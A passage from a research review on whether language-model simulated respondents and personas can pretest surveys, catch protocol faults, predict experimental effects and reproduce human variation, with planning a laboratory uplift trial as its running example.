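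In the most encouraging cases, the simulation found something that fieldwork had also found. The researcher who ran the Ethiopian survey had recently corrected faults similar to the one about the SIM card. Another researcher saw so many themes from his own interviews among the missed opportunities that he asked whether the system had his data. These cases show that the system can find real faults, but we can't tell how often it does without a count of the faults it missed.

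The personas could be useful without being convincing. One researcher who studies people in India thought they resembled a 1980s stereotype but considered the criticisms accurate. Another largely ignored the personas' reasoning because they were fictitious, but still rated the system very useful. These reactions support the claim that personas can expose a fault without being realistic, but a critic without any personas might have done nearly as well.

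### How models compare with survey experts and real respondents

Researchers can measure how many faults a model detects by planting them. Sturgis, Roberts and Robinson (2026), in *LLMs for survey pretesting*, used 20 questions with deliberate flaws and seven sound ones from the European Social Survey. They compared three prompts that had a model simulate a cognitive interview against a simpler prompt that asked it to review the questions as an expert. The best interview prompt found 75% of the known problems and raised few false alarms. The interviews and the expert reviews found different types of problem, which is a reason to use both.

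Performance varied with the prompt and the model. Structured prompts that worked well on open-weight models did poorly on the one proprietary model in the study. The open-weight models found more of the faults but were much worse at telling flawed questions from sound ones. A team therefore cannot assume that a 75% detection rate will carry over to its own set-up. It could plant a few faults in its own materials and see how many the model finds, but this would only test for the kinds of mistake the team had already thought of. The method is still cheap enough to try, at a few dollars for a 20-question survey.

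In *Survey question evaluation at scale*, Roberts, Sturgis and colleagues (2026) compared the problems that models and people found in 118 draft questions written by master's students. They used a standard checklist, the QAS-99, which requires 27 yes-or-no decisions about each question. GPT-4 flagged an average of 3.5 problems per question, the students flagged 6.3 in their own questions, and an expert with more than 20 years' experience flagged 12.1.

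Three experts, GPT-4, and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 all reviewed a subset of 30 questions. The table shows the share of possible problems that each flagged on five parts of the checklist.

| Type of problem | GPT-4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Experts (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear wording | 33% | 36% | 58% |
| Unwarranted assumptions | 13% | 20% | 42% |
| Knowledge and memory | 9% | 18% | 29% |
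| Sensitive topics or wording | 10% | 31% | 39% |
| Response options | 9% | 21% | 37% |

The newer model came much closer to the experts on sensitive questions, but was hardly better than GPT-4 at noticing unclear wording. Flagging more problems is not always an improvement, since some may be trivial. The experts averaged between 7.3 and 11.3 problems per question and agreed on only 72% of the decisions. Models sometimes flag more problems than experts do. Roberts and colleagues cite an earlier study by Metheney and Yehle in which GPT models used a shortened checklist. In about 15% of cases the models flagged problems that a human expert had not, and in about 5% they missed problems that the expert had found.

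In that research the model acts as a reviewer. The most direct evidence on whether it can stand in for the respondent in a cognitive interview is discouraging. Lenzner and Hadler, of the German social science institute GESIS, gave ChatGPT ten questions they had already tested on real people. Their preliminary results appear in ESRA's *Evaluating applications of generative artificial intelligence in questionnaire design, evaluation and testing* (2025), the programme of a session at a European survey research conference. The model's results often overlapped with the experts' when it looked for problems, suggested follow-up questions or sorted people's answers into categories, but its simulated answers to the follow-up questions matched the real ones only marginally.

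Hazra and colleagues' argument doesn't require simulated answers to match those of real participants. But a model whose answers rarely resemble real ones will probably also miss some of the ways people misunderstand a question. Running more personas won't reveal a misreading that the model never generates.

A model might miss a misreading partly because it knows too much. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, simulated 1,271 participants in a survey of the Baltimore area, giving the model each person's answers to 258 earlier questions. Only 4% of the simulated residents knew nothing about a neighbourhood called Homeland, compared with 56% of real ones. They studied how to predict which questions will produce useful answers, and they state that the study does not test comprehension. The equivalent in a laboratory trial would be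 a simulated novice who reads "transfer an aliquot" without hesitation, although most real novices would not know that an aliquot is a measured portion. A team would do better to ask a model directly for every term that a beginner might not know than to wait for a persona to get confused.

Another option is to have the model interview human respondents. *Where's the Evidence that Respondents Understand Your Survey Questions?* describes a chatbot that asks people how they interpret a question, so researchers can interview far more people than usual. The interviews revealed large gaps between what researchers meant and what respondents understood, even for some of the most common survey questions. This is an attractive compromise for an uplift trial. Recruiting people costs more than using personas, but each respondent needs only half an hour at a computer, and the respondents can be real novices.

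### Protocols that run as programs

A study can also fail because of its procedure, for instance if nobody has decided what happens to a participant who arrives late. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that turns a written protocol into a computer program. The program uses a Show command to give participants information and an Ask command to collect their answers. Ordinary code handles the rest, such as assigning people to groups, repeating a task or calculating a score.

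For the bicycle trial, such a program might assign each participant to an arm, show the instructions, ask every half hour whether the gears work, and start an exit survey after two hours. To write it, the team would have to decide what happens if a participant gives up after an hour. If the program sends that participant straight to an exit survey that includes a question about how long the repair took, a trial run will soon show that the question doesn't fit people who never finished the repair.

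Liu and colleagues asked 12 social scientists to try the tool on published studies they knew well. It flagged 98 items of missing, unclear or conflicting information, between 4 and 15 per study. The social scientists typically took about 20 minutes to review and approve a protocol. In one of Liu and colleagues' own demonstrations, the tool could not read several values that an older experiment depended on, and it marked the gap instead of making up plausible numbers. All 12 social scientists said they would use the tool before collecting human data.

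The 98 items came from converting the papers into a structured description, before any simulated participant answered a question. They support writing protocols out in full but provide little evidence about personas. Personas are often unnecessary even for the trial run, since a script that picks answers at random will also reach the faulty question about repair time. They become useful when a step depends on free text, such as a participant's account of what they tried.

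Simulated participants also allow a type of probe that is difficult with real people. Liu and colleagues' tool can interrupt a simulated participant to ask how it interprets an instruction, then leave the exchange out of its memory. The same question might make a real person pay more attention to the instruction. But the simulated memory is also unrealistic, because by default it keeps everything the program has shown the participant. A real novice may read a safety rule on the first day and remember half of it three weeks later.

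*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a "simulate-then-validate" approach, in which researchers use simulated runs to find problems such as a misunderstood task, then test the chosen design on people. In an uplift trial, simulated runs can cover only the parts that consist of exchanging text. They can't test lab work such as growing cells, because a simulated participant's report of success or failure would not be based on any real cells.

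### An example: the paperwork for a laboratory trial

Suppose a team is planning an eight-week trial in which novices learn to grow human cells, with or without an AI model. The team wants to check four pieces of text before recruiting anyone. The drafts below and the readings of them are invented.

| Draft text | Readings that personas might produce |
|---|---|
| Screening question: "Do you have laboratory experience?" | A retired accountant counts chemistry lessons at school and answers yes. An electrician who brews beer at home sterilises equipment every month but answers no. |
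| Success criterion: "By the end, healthy cells must cover at least 80% of the flask." | "The end" could be the last session or the day the participant hands in the flask. Someone with three flasks doesn't know whether the best one counts. |
| Rule for the control arm: "You may use the internet but not AI." | The rule might or might not cover AI-written summaries in search results, translation apps, or advice from a flatmate who has asked a chatbot. |
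| Exit survey: "How useful were the AI model and the training?" | Someone in the control arm had no AI model and rates only the training. Someone who liked the training but not the model chooses the middle of the scale. |

The screening question could exclude the accountant, who is a novice, and admit the electrician, who has practised a relevant skill for years. The team could instead ask whether people have handled living cells, DNA or sterile equipment since leaving school, whether in a job, course or hobby, and for roughly how many hours. It can test the new wording on the personas too. Their answers can't show where to set the limit on experience, because that depends on how much experience helps with lab work. In the Active Site trial, prior biology experience did not detectably predict success.

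The personas' responses would show that the success criterion needs a date and a rule about multiple flasks, and might also raise the question of who decides what counts as 80%. The team needs real flasks and assessors to find out whether two people looking through a microscope would agree on that figure. Whether the cells can cover 80% of the flask in the time available depends on the cells, the incubator and the supplies. The Active Site researchers had to lower two of their thresholds because of the supplies they had provided, a problem that no reading of the instructions would have revealed.

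Personas would probably help most with the tool rule, because the difficulty lies almost entirely in the wording. The team could ask each persona to list everything it might do to look up an unfamiliar term, then decide which of those things to allow. Someone who uses current products should check the list, since it will not include search features released after the model's training. Participants may still break a perfectly clear rule when they have a phone in their pocket and five weeks of failed experiments behind them. A persona does not face that temptation, so its correct explanation of the rule does not show that participants will follow it.

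The draft exit survey combines two questions in one, a common fault that a model could find without personas. Asking whether people broke the tool rule is more sensitive. A persona may reason that it would rather not admit to cheating, which could prompt the team to offer an amnesty, but it can't show how many participants would lie or whether an amnesty would make them more honest. When asked how many hours they spent with the AI model in the first fortnight, simulated participants have either no fortnight to look back on or a full written record of it, while real participants have to guess. The team should therefore take the figure from the model's usage logs instead.

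Other faults don't appear in the paperwork. An instruction to tap the flask gently may be clear to every reader and still leave a novice unsure how hard to tap. Labels may come off in the freezer, or eight people may need the only microscope at the same time. A technician and a few novices could find many of these problems in a day or two at the bench. Cultures may take weeks to become contaminated, and participants may take weeks to lose interest, so the team also needs a pilot that lasts for weeks.

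## Can simulated respondents predict a study's average effect?

Language models have predicted the average effects of experiments surprisingly well, but mostly in experiments where people read a short text and then give an opinion.

### The evidence from survey experiments

The strongest evidence comes from *Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*. The researchers collected 70 preregistered survey experiments with nationally representative US samples and a total of 119,330 participants. In a typical survey experiment, one group reads a message, such as an argument for vaccination, another group doesn't, and both answer the same questions. The 70 experiments provided 469 effects to predict.

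GPT-4 received a description of a hypothetical American, the text that one group had read and a survey question, and estimated how that person would answer. The researchers did this for a representative set of descriptions in every group and then subtracted:

predicted effect = average simulated answer with the message − average simulated answer without it.

The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. An earlier version of the study, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues' *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85 on a slightly different set of effects, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none.

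Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 15 megastudies, large experiments that compare many interventions at once. The correlations across these 606 effects were lower, though still comparable to those of pooled experts. One possible reason is that the interventions in a megastudy often share a goal and differ less in strength, which makes them harder to rank.

The economist Steve Bickley, commenting on the *Nature* paper, notes that combining the model's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone, and that accuracy was somewhat better for white and Republican samples than for others.

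### What a high correlation leaves open

Suppose five messages change opinion by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points, and a model predicts 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The correlation is a perfect 1, but every prediction is twice the real effect. According to Bickley, GPT-4 made this kind of error, predicting effects around twice as big as the real ones.

That matters a lot when choosing a sample size, but little when choosing the best message. If a simulation predicted that AI would raise success at bicycle repair from 20% to 40%, the team would recruit about 80 people per arm for 80% power. If AI actually raised success only to 30%, the trial would have about a 30% chance of detecting the effect.

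The amount by which simulated respondents exaggerate effects varies, so halving every prediction would not reliably correct it. *LLMs in the Lab* compared simulated data from three AI products with real data on a social judgement task and a maths reasoning task. All three got the direction of the effects right, but Gemini consistently overestimated their size, while Perplexity came closest to the human data. To find the right correction for a new kind of study, a team needs human results from that kind of study.

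Even with the right correction, a single prediction can be far off. With a correlation of r, the typical remaining error is √(1 − r²) times the original spread of the effects. For r = 0.85 this is 53%, so the simulation removes a little under half of the uncertainty about any one effect. That is very useful for screening hundreds of messages, where errors can average out, but a team planning one $1.9 million trial has only one main effect to predict and cannot rely on averaging.

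The subtraction also hides errors in the base rate. If the model overestimates support for vaccination by 15 points in both groups, the predicted effect is still correct. A good record of predicting effects is therefore no evidence that a model can predict how many people will succeed without AI, the number that the designers of the Active Site trial got most wrong.

### Replications of psychology experiments

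In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (2024), Cui and colleagues had GPT-4 play the participants in 154 published experiments from psychology and management. These experiments present people with a written scenario, which suits a language model. GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the 618 main effects in direction and statistical significance, but only 47% of the 138 interaction effects, where one factor changes the effect of another. An uplift trial tests for an interaction when it measures whether AI helps novices more than experts.

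The simulated effect sizes were much less accurate. Only 19% of the simulations' confidence intervals contained the original effect size, and most simulated effects were larger than the upper limit of the original study's confidence interval. GPT-4 also produced significant results for about 72% of the effects that had not been significant in people. A later version of the study covers 156 experiments and several models. According to *This human study did not involve human subjects*, that version found that models reproduced up to 81% of main effects and produced significant results for up to 83% of the original null results.

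These false alarms make a significant result in a simulation nearly useless on its own. Suppose a team has 100 ideas, of which 50 work, and the simulation produces a significant effect for 76% of the ideas that work and 72% of those that don't. The team would get significant results for 38 ideas that work and 36 that don't, so choosing ideas this way would be barely better than picking at random. The true false-alarm rate is probably somewhat lower, since some of the original studies that found no effect may have been too small to detect a real one.

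This is compatible with the good results from the survey experiments. When simulated answers hardly vary, even a trivial difference between two groups is statistically significant, and with enough personas any difference will be. The simulated effects can still be in roughly the right order by size. A team that simulates several designs should therefore compare the effect sizes and ignore the p-values.

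### Did the model already know the answers?

A model may predict a published result correctly because the paper was in its training data. This is called training-data leakage, and it means that a test of prediction partly measures memory. It is a particular worry with famous experiments, which textbooks, blogs and lecture notes describe repeatedly.

The best safeguard is to test the model on results that were not yet public when its training data ended. Ashokkumar and colleagues did this, and the correlations remained high. In the earlier version, the correlation for unpublished studies was 0.90, slightly higher than for the whole set. Memory of the individual results therefore can't explain the model's success.

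The model may still have learned from similar studies. For example, an unpublished experiment on how to word an appeal for donations resembles dozens of published ones. Predicting from similar studies is legitimate, and a good human forecaster would do it too, but it works best where there are many earlier experiments. There have been few uplift trials, and their results disagree, so the model has much less to learn from.

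This safeguard is also temporary, because each new model has more recent training data. Results that were safe for testing GPT-4 may not be safe for testing its successors, in which case researchers need either new unpublished results or data they collect themselves.

### Beliefs that move differently

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) collected new data and compared each simulated participant with the real person it was based on. They asked 391 people in the UK for their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. Participants rated their agreement on a five-point scale, read three Reddit comments and rated it again. Six models then simulated each person from their demographic details, personality scores, familiarity with the topic and first rating.

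The simulations predicted averages quite well. Five of the six models showed no statistically significant tendency to answer too high or too low. GPT-5-Mini was the closest, with an average error of 0.01 points. Its answers for individuals were off by 0.82 points on average, a large error on a five-point scale, but the answers that were too high and too low cancelled out. The models also differed systematically from people on some topics and sets of comments, and those differences partly cancelled out. A trial usually has only one topic, so its designers can't count on differences between topics cancelling out.

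People often kept their original view, but when they changed it, they tended to change it a lot. The models made small changes more often and gave too many neutral answers. They were no better than chance at predicting which comments a person would find convincing.

A simulation can get an average roughly right and an experimental effect wrong. In one comparison, half of the participants saw a statement supporting basic income, and the other half saw one opposing it. Among people, support fell by 0.43 points in the first group and 0.36 in the second after they read the comments. Gemini 3 Flash predicted falls of 0.54 and 0.05. Its average was not far off, but the wording of the statement made a difference of 0.49 points in the simulation and 0.07 in people.

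The models needed the real first ratings to predict the final views. When they had to generate the first ratings from the rest of the persona, all six got the starting views wrong and then failed to predict the final ones. Removing the demographic and personality details made no consistent difference in the three models that Pohl and colleagues tested this way. For an uplift trial, the equivalent of a first rating might be a short practical test taken before the trial, while details such as a persona's age and occupation may contribute very little.

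### Seeing a logo without reacting to it

Marketing firms already sell simulated consumers for testing logos and packaging. Tsai and Lai (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Perceiving*, tested simulated consumers on six well-known experiments about visual design. They used an older and a newer OpenAI model, each with two prompt formats. Each simulated consumer had an age, gender and location, saw one image, gave ratings and explained them. Each experiment used as many simulated consumers as the original study had participants, between 69 and 220.

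No combination of model and format reproduced more than two of the six effects, even though the models always identified the feature that the experiment had varied. For example, they distinguished a round logo from an angular one. The table shows the results with plain-text prompts.

| What the original studies found in people | GPT-4o-mini (2024) | GPT-5.4-mini (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| A more descriptive logo makes a brand seem more authentic | Reproduced | No clear effect |
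| People choose less saturated images for distant events | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| A round logo makes a product seem more comfortable | Reversed | Reproduced |
| An asymmetrical logo makes a brand seem more exciting | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| A more saturated product looks bigger | Just short of significance | Reproduced |
| An unstable-looking logo makes safety products seem more useful | No clear effect | No clear effect |

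The reversal is the most worrying result. GPT-4o-mini rated a sofa as more comfortable with an angular logo. Its explanation, that the shape suggested better support, sounds sensible, so a manager with no human data would have had little reason to doubt it. The models' training data may well have included descriptions of these findings, which are published and have dozens or hundreds of citations, but if so, it didn't help much.

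Tsai and Lai then added the original study's statistical results to the prompt. GPT-5.4-mini reproduced six of seven effects (one experiment had two outcomes), while GPT-4o-mini reproduced only three. Even then, the effects were often too small. For logo descriptiveness, GPT-5.4-mini's effect was about half the human one, whereas simulations of the survey experiments exaggerated effects. This approach can't help predict an unknown result, because it requires knowing the result already, but it might help with a variation on a study that somebody has already run.

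The simulated answers also varied far less than the human ones. Tsai and Lai calculated the SD ratio (simulated SD divided by human SD) for the eight experimental groups with a published human standard deviation. Without any evidence in the prompt, the average ratio was between 0.34 and 0.50, depending on the model and format. In one group, every simulated consumer rated the sofa's durability 7. Adding the original results to the prompt raised the ratio to between 0.40 and 0.49 for the newer model but lowered it to about 0.3 for the older one. Raising the temperature made little difference in the one experiment where Tsai and Lai tried it, and varying the personas' age and gender did not restore the spread either.

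The narrow spread also makes one of the successes less impressive. GPT-5.4-mini's effect of logo shape on comfort was almost exactly the human size, but Tsai and Lai measured effects relative to how much the answers varied. If the simulated answers varied less than half as much as the human ones, as they did on average, the difference in points between the logo shapes would also have been less than half the human difference, and the two errors would have cancelled out.

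### Playing participants or forecasting the result

Researchers can also skip the personas and ask a model what a study will find. For the bicycle trial, they would give it the protocol and ask what percentage of each arm will fix the gears. The model can then draw on what it has learned about studies, such as that participants drop out and that most interventions have smaller effects than hoped, which a persona of a 20-year-old history student is not supposed to know. The method Ashokkumar and colleagues used is somewhere in between, since GPT-4 estimated how a described person would answer but was not asked to predict the overall effect.

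Language models have also done well when asked to forecast results directly. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, had models forecast the results of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated at 0.89 with the real effects, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts. The correlation for the older GPT-3.5 was only 0.07. Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Experts in Predicting Study Outcomes* reports that language models predicted the results of neuroscience studies with 81% accuracy, compared with 63% for human experts. A model specialised in neuroscience reached 86%.

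*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) examined behaviour rather than opinions. Its system predicted the outcomes of 276 field experiments, which test interventions on people in everyday settings, with 78% accuracy, but it did worse on complex social issues. This is encouraging for studies of behaviour, though the direction of an outcome is easier to predict than its size.

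These figures can't show which method is better, because the studies and their measures of accuracy differ. Manning, Zhu and Horton compared the two methods more directly in *Automated Social Science*. They had language models act out scenes such as a negotiation and an auction, and separately asked a model to predict the results. The model usually predicted the direction of an effect but not its size. In the auction, the simulation closely matched economic theory, while the model's direct predictions of the price were inaccurate. Acting out a situation can therefore produce information that a direct question does not. But the study compared the forecasts with simulations and theory, so it doesn't show which method better predicts how real people behave.

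*Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) tested whether personas improve predictions by comparing simulated respondents with and without them on three tasks from the psychology of judgement. Both versions reproduced the two effects that people showed. The third task tested whether people think less of a proposal when it comes from an opponent, and the human participants showed no clear effect. The version with personas also showed none, while the version without them wrongly showed one. Personas also brought the spread of answers closer to the human spread on two of the tasks. Three tasks provide only weak evidence that personas help, and the result fits poorly with Pohl and colleagues' finding that demographic details made no consistent difference.

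Both methods are cheap enough for a team planning a trial to use. If simulating a thousand personas gives a predicted success rate of 40% for novices, and asking the same model directly gives 10%, at least one figure is badly wrong and the team has learned that it needs a pilot.

### From opinions to performance

A respondent in a survey experiment reads for a minute or two and ticks a box. Language models learn from text, and people write a great deal about their opinions. An uplift trial measures whether somebody can do something after hours or weeks of trying. The result depends on manual skill, patience, equipment and luck, and people write much less about these things.

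The maths task in *LLMs in the Lab* and the field experiments in Chen and colleagues' study are closer to an uplift trial than an opinion survey is. In both, the models did best at predicting the direction of effects. In an uplift trial, people usually think they already know the direction. Every group of forecasters in the Active Site survey expected AI to help, but the designers needed to know how much it would help and how many novices would succeed without it.

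Matching the control arm does not show that a simulation will predict an intervention's effect correctly. *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* (2026) describes a study by Li and Ji that covered 11 interventions, 59,508 participants and three families of models. In that study, a simulation could describe people's answers well and still be wrong about how an intervention changed them. Prompts that made the simulation more realistic did not reliably make the predicted effects more accurate. The errors varied with how closely attitudes and behaviour were linked, among other factors. So even if simulated novices succeeded exactly 6.6% of the time without AI, their success rate with AI could be far off.

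The same paper cites work by Lin and colleagues showing that an intervention can change the kind of person a model simulates, even when the persona stays the same. If the prompt for the AI arm tells an electrician that he has a powerful AI model to help him, the language model might simulate an electrician who is keener on technology than the one in the control arm. Some of the predicted uplift would then come from comparing different sorts of people, a problem that randomisation prevents in a real trial.

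Simulated participants may also be too willing to take advice. Pohl and colleagues cite an experiment by Rieger and Roesler in which language models adjusted their estimates towards advice far more readily than people did. Real novices ignore good suggestions, misread them or stop asking. If simulated participants in the AI arm followed every suggestion, the trial would exaggerate the uplift. But a model playing a novice already has much of the information the AI assistant would provide, which could make the assistant look useless. Nobody can say in advance which error would be larger.

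Some parts of an uplift trial resemble a survey experiment. A team might want to know which of four recruitment messages will attract the most interest, or which wording of an amnesty will make the most people say they would admit to breaking the rules. The evidence from the 70 experiments applies fairly directly here, because the team only needs a ranking. Ranking the trial's tasks by how much AI helps with them would be more valuable. The Active Site designers expected the largest gain on DNA assembly, but the trial found no gain there. We don't know whether a model would have ranked the tasks better, but researchers could test this.

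### A blind test

None of the studies above had a model forecast an uplift trial. Parry and colleagues did collect forecasts of the Active Site results, but from 77 people. To find out whether a model can do this, researchers would need to record its forecasts before anyone knows the results.

The team would choose the model and write the prompts before the trial starts, then give the forecasts to someone outside the project. The model would receive the protocol, instructions and recruitment criteria, but no internet access. It would make one set of predictions by playing the participants and another by forecasting the results directly. Each set would include the success rate in both arms, the uplift as a difference and as a ratio, and the share of people completing each intermediate step, all with uncertainty ranges. Human forecasters would answer the same questions. The team should also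 record some crude guesses, such as no uplift or the base rate from the most similar earlier trial, because a simulation that can't beat these isn't worth running.

A rough version of this test is already possible. Tsai and Lai give August 2025 as the end of GPT-5.4-mini's training data. The Active Site trial ended that month, and Hong and colleagues published the results in 2026, so somebody could ask the model to predict them now, with web search switched off. But the person writing the prompts could look up the results. If the first prompt gave a base rate of 45% and they knew the real one was lower, they might be tempted to add a sentence about how clumsy beginners are and try again.

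One trial would provide little evidence, especially if it ended with only nine successes. The intermediate steps provide more results to compare, but because the same people attempt all of them, they provide less evidence than the same number of separate trials. Even if models had made sealed forecasts for all 16 trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed, a correlation of 0.85 with the results would be compatible with a true correlation from 0.61 to 0.95. But forecasts cost almost nothing compared with the trials, so every team running a trial could add a sealed forecast to its preregistration, and the evidence would accumulate.

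## How much of the variation between people do simulated respondents lose, and why?

Even with a perfect forecast of a trial's average result, its designers would not know how much the participants will differ from one another. The marketing simulations in the previous section reproduced half or less of the human spread. Opinion surveys provide many more human answers for comparison, and simulations of them lose anywhere from a little of the spread to almost all of it. A simulation can also have the right amount of spread and still be wrong about which people hold which opinions.

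### Three ways to get the spread wrong

The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation (SD), roughly the distance of a typical answer from the average. The SD ratio, the simulated SD divided by the human SD, is 1 if the spread is right and below 1 if the simulated answers are too alike. Suppose five people rate, from 0 to 10, how confident they are at repairing things and at using chatbots. The table compares their answers with three faulty simulations. The numbers are invented, and every column averages 5.

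| | Repairs (real) | Chatbots (real) | Repairs, too narrow | Chatbots, too tightly linked to repairs | Repairs, wrong people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 1 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Ben | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Carla | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Dan | 8 | 8 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| Elif | 9 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| SD | 3.54 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 3.54 |

The narrow simulation has an SD ratio of 1/3.54, or 0.28. It puts the five people in nearly the right order, but it includes no experts and no very weak performers.

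The simulated answers about confidence with chatbots have exactly the right spread. But among the real people, confidence with chatbots was almost unrelated to confidence at repairs (a correlation of −0.14). If the simulation gets the repair answers right, the correlation among simulated people is 0.99, so those who are more confident with chatbots are almost always more confident at repairs too.

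The last column contains the same five numbers as the real repair answers, so its SD ratio is 1. But the simulation assigns them to the wrong people, and the correlation between simulated and real answers is zero. A team that checked only the SD ratio for each question would catch the narrow simulation but miss the other two.

### Answers that bunch together

Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, describe an early study in which Bisbee and colleagues (2024) compared simulated opinion scores with the American National Election Studies. The averages were similar, but the simulated answers varied less. The relationships between people's characteristics and their opinions also often differed from those in the human data, sometimes even in direction.

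Newer models still give answers that vary too little. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* used GPT-5.4 to simulate 2,012 Singaporeans who had taken part in the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. The model was given 14 demographic facts about each person and answered 27 questions as that person 30 times. The average answers were moderately accurate, typically off by 0.4 of a human standard deviation. But the simulated answers varied less than the human ones on every question, and the ratio of simulated to human standard deviation averaged 0.24.

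The table shows some of the questions about whether something is justifiable, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always).

| | SD, people | SD, simulated | SD ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality | 2.99 | 2.08 | 0.70 |
| Divorce | 2.86 | 1.24 | 0.43 |
| Euthanasia | 3.17 | 1.18 | 0.37 |
| Death penalty | 2.99 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Parents beating children | 2.48 | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| Benefits fraud | 2.20 | 0.00 | 0 |

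People's views varied as much on the death penalty as on homosexuality, but the simulation kept 70% of the spread on one and 21% on the other. A team therefore can't apply the same correction to every question. The gap may be partly because religion and age, which the personas included, predict views on homosexuality better than views on the death penalty.

A sample this narrow leaves out minority views. The average human answer on benefits fraud was 2.51, so a fair number of Singaporeans saw some excuse for it, but all 60,360 simulated answers were 1. Some of the human answers may have been slips or misreadings of the scale, but this hardly matters to a team planning a trial, because its participants will make such mistakes too.

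The European personas in *Answering the persona, not the person* had the same problem. Each of the 14,000 personas described a real respondent to the European Social Survey. Of the real respondents, 20.1% said they were not at all interested in politics, but only 0.1% of the simulated answers said this. "Quite interested" made up 80% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers and 89% of GPT-5-mini's, compared with 33% of real respondents' answers. People who are uninterested in a subject are probably also the most likely to skim the instructions or drop out of a trial, so a pre-test that underrepresents them may miss these behaviors.

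Li and colleagues divided 6,475 Americans into 395 groups by sex, race, education and religion, and compared the spread of views on abortion within each group with the spread of GPT-4's answers for the same group. In 40% of the groups, more than 95% of the real people chose the same answer. GPT-4's answers were that uniform in 80% of the groups. On a question about unauthorised immigrants, the figures were 30% for real people and nearly 100% for GPT-4. The true gap is probably wider, because many of the groups contained only a few survey respondents, who can easily all agree by chance.

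Personas that include opinions as well as demographic facts have kept much more of the spread. Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, used a 2024 Taiwanese election survey. They gave three models five demographic facts about each person and the person's answers to 28 questions, then had the models predict their answers to 14 others. The average SD ratios were 0.67, 0.84 and 0.85. (Ku and colleagues call this a variance ratio, but they calculate it from standard deviations.) One model matched the human spread almost exactly on how well the government had handled covid, but no model got above 0.46 on whether a strong leader who ignores parliament would be a good thing. The prompts also included the share of the population that chose each answer, which may have helped.

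The European personas listed 21 personal values, such as how much the person cared about tradition or adventure. Converting the published variances (the squares of standard deviations) gives SD ratios of about 0.93 for Gemini and 0.78 for GPT-5-mini. On six of the 15 questions, Gemini's answers varied more than people's did. These studies used different models and questions from the Singaporean one, so the richer personas may not fully explain the smaller loss of variation.

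### Opinions that line up too neatly

Someone's view on immigration gives only a rough idea of their view on taxes, and very little idea of whether they trust their neighbours. In simulated samples, such opinions tend to be much more strongly correlated than they are among real people.

*Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compared personas from 28 models with respondents to the 2024 US General Social Survey on 52 questions about attitudes. A single underlying scale, like the left-right scale that summarises many political opinions, accounted for substantially more of the variation in answers among personas than among people. The personas also lacked the weaker patterns that remain once the main scale is set aside. When Barrie and Cerina accounted for the personas' demographic traits, the links between opinions weakened much more for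 the models than for people, which suggests that the models had derived many opinions from the same few traits.

*Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data* (2026) measured how much more strongly simulated respondents' answers correlate than people's do. Across 171 pairs of opinion questions, the median correlation, ignoring sign, was 0.13 among people, 0.48 for Claude Opus 5, and between 0.64 and 0.70 for three open-weight models.

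The European study expresses the same problem as a number of dimensions, or how many separate patterns it takes to describe people's answers. Its measure, the participation ratio, works out as

PR = N / (1 + (N − 1) × m),

where N is the number of questions and m is the average squared correlation between pairs of them. If 15 questions have nothing to do with one another, PR is 15. If every answer follows from every other, it is 1. People scored 9.67, Gemini 5.03 and GPT-5-mini 5.31. Working backwards, the typical correlation was about 0.20 among people and almost twice that in the simulations.

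If a model answers many questions in one run, its earlier answers can influence the later ones, which may strengthen the links between answers. This can't be the whole explanation, because the European personas answered each question in a separate run with no memory of the others.

Correlations between simulated respondents' answers are sometimes too weak instead. In the Singaporean simulation, opinions about the effects of immigration were less closely related than among real people, though opinions about ethics were slightly more closely related. In *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), skill with numbers correlated at 0.28 with real people's choices in a well-known puzzle about risk, but at only 0.11 in one of the simulations.

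Links that are too strong are easier to overlook, because clear patterns look like good data. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) sensibly recommends that evaluators count it as a failure when simulated data have a cleaner structure than human data. In an uplift trial with several tasks, too many simulated participants would pass every task and too many would fail every task. The Active Site designers had to guess how strongly success at one task correlated with success at another, and personas with this fault would have led them to overestimate it.

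### Plausible answers, wrong people

Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, tested whether each real person has a close match in the simulated sample. For each person, they found the simulated respondent with the most similar set of 100 answers and measured the distance between the two sets. They took the 95th percentile of these distances, which reflects the people who are hardest to match, and divided it by the same measure calculated between real people. A result of 1 means that the simulated sample covers real people as well as a second human sample would, and higher numbers mean worse coverage.

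The test covered American respondents to the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies, and it used six language models and three simple statistical methods.

| Source of the respondents | World Values Survey | Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| A second sample of real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Statistical model of answers and the links between pairs of them | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Statistical model of two groups of people, each with its own answer shares | 1.11 | 1.14 |
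| Each answer drawn independently | 1.16 | 1.25 |
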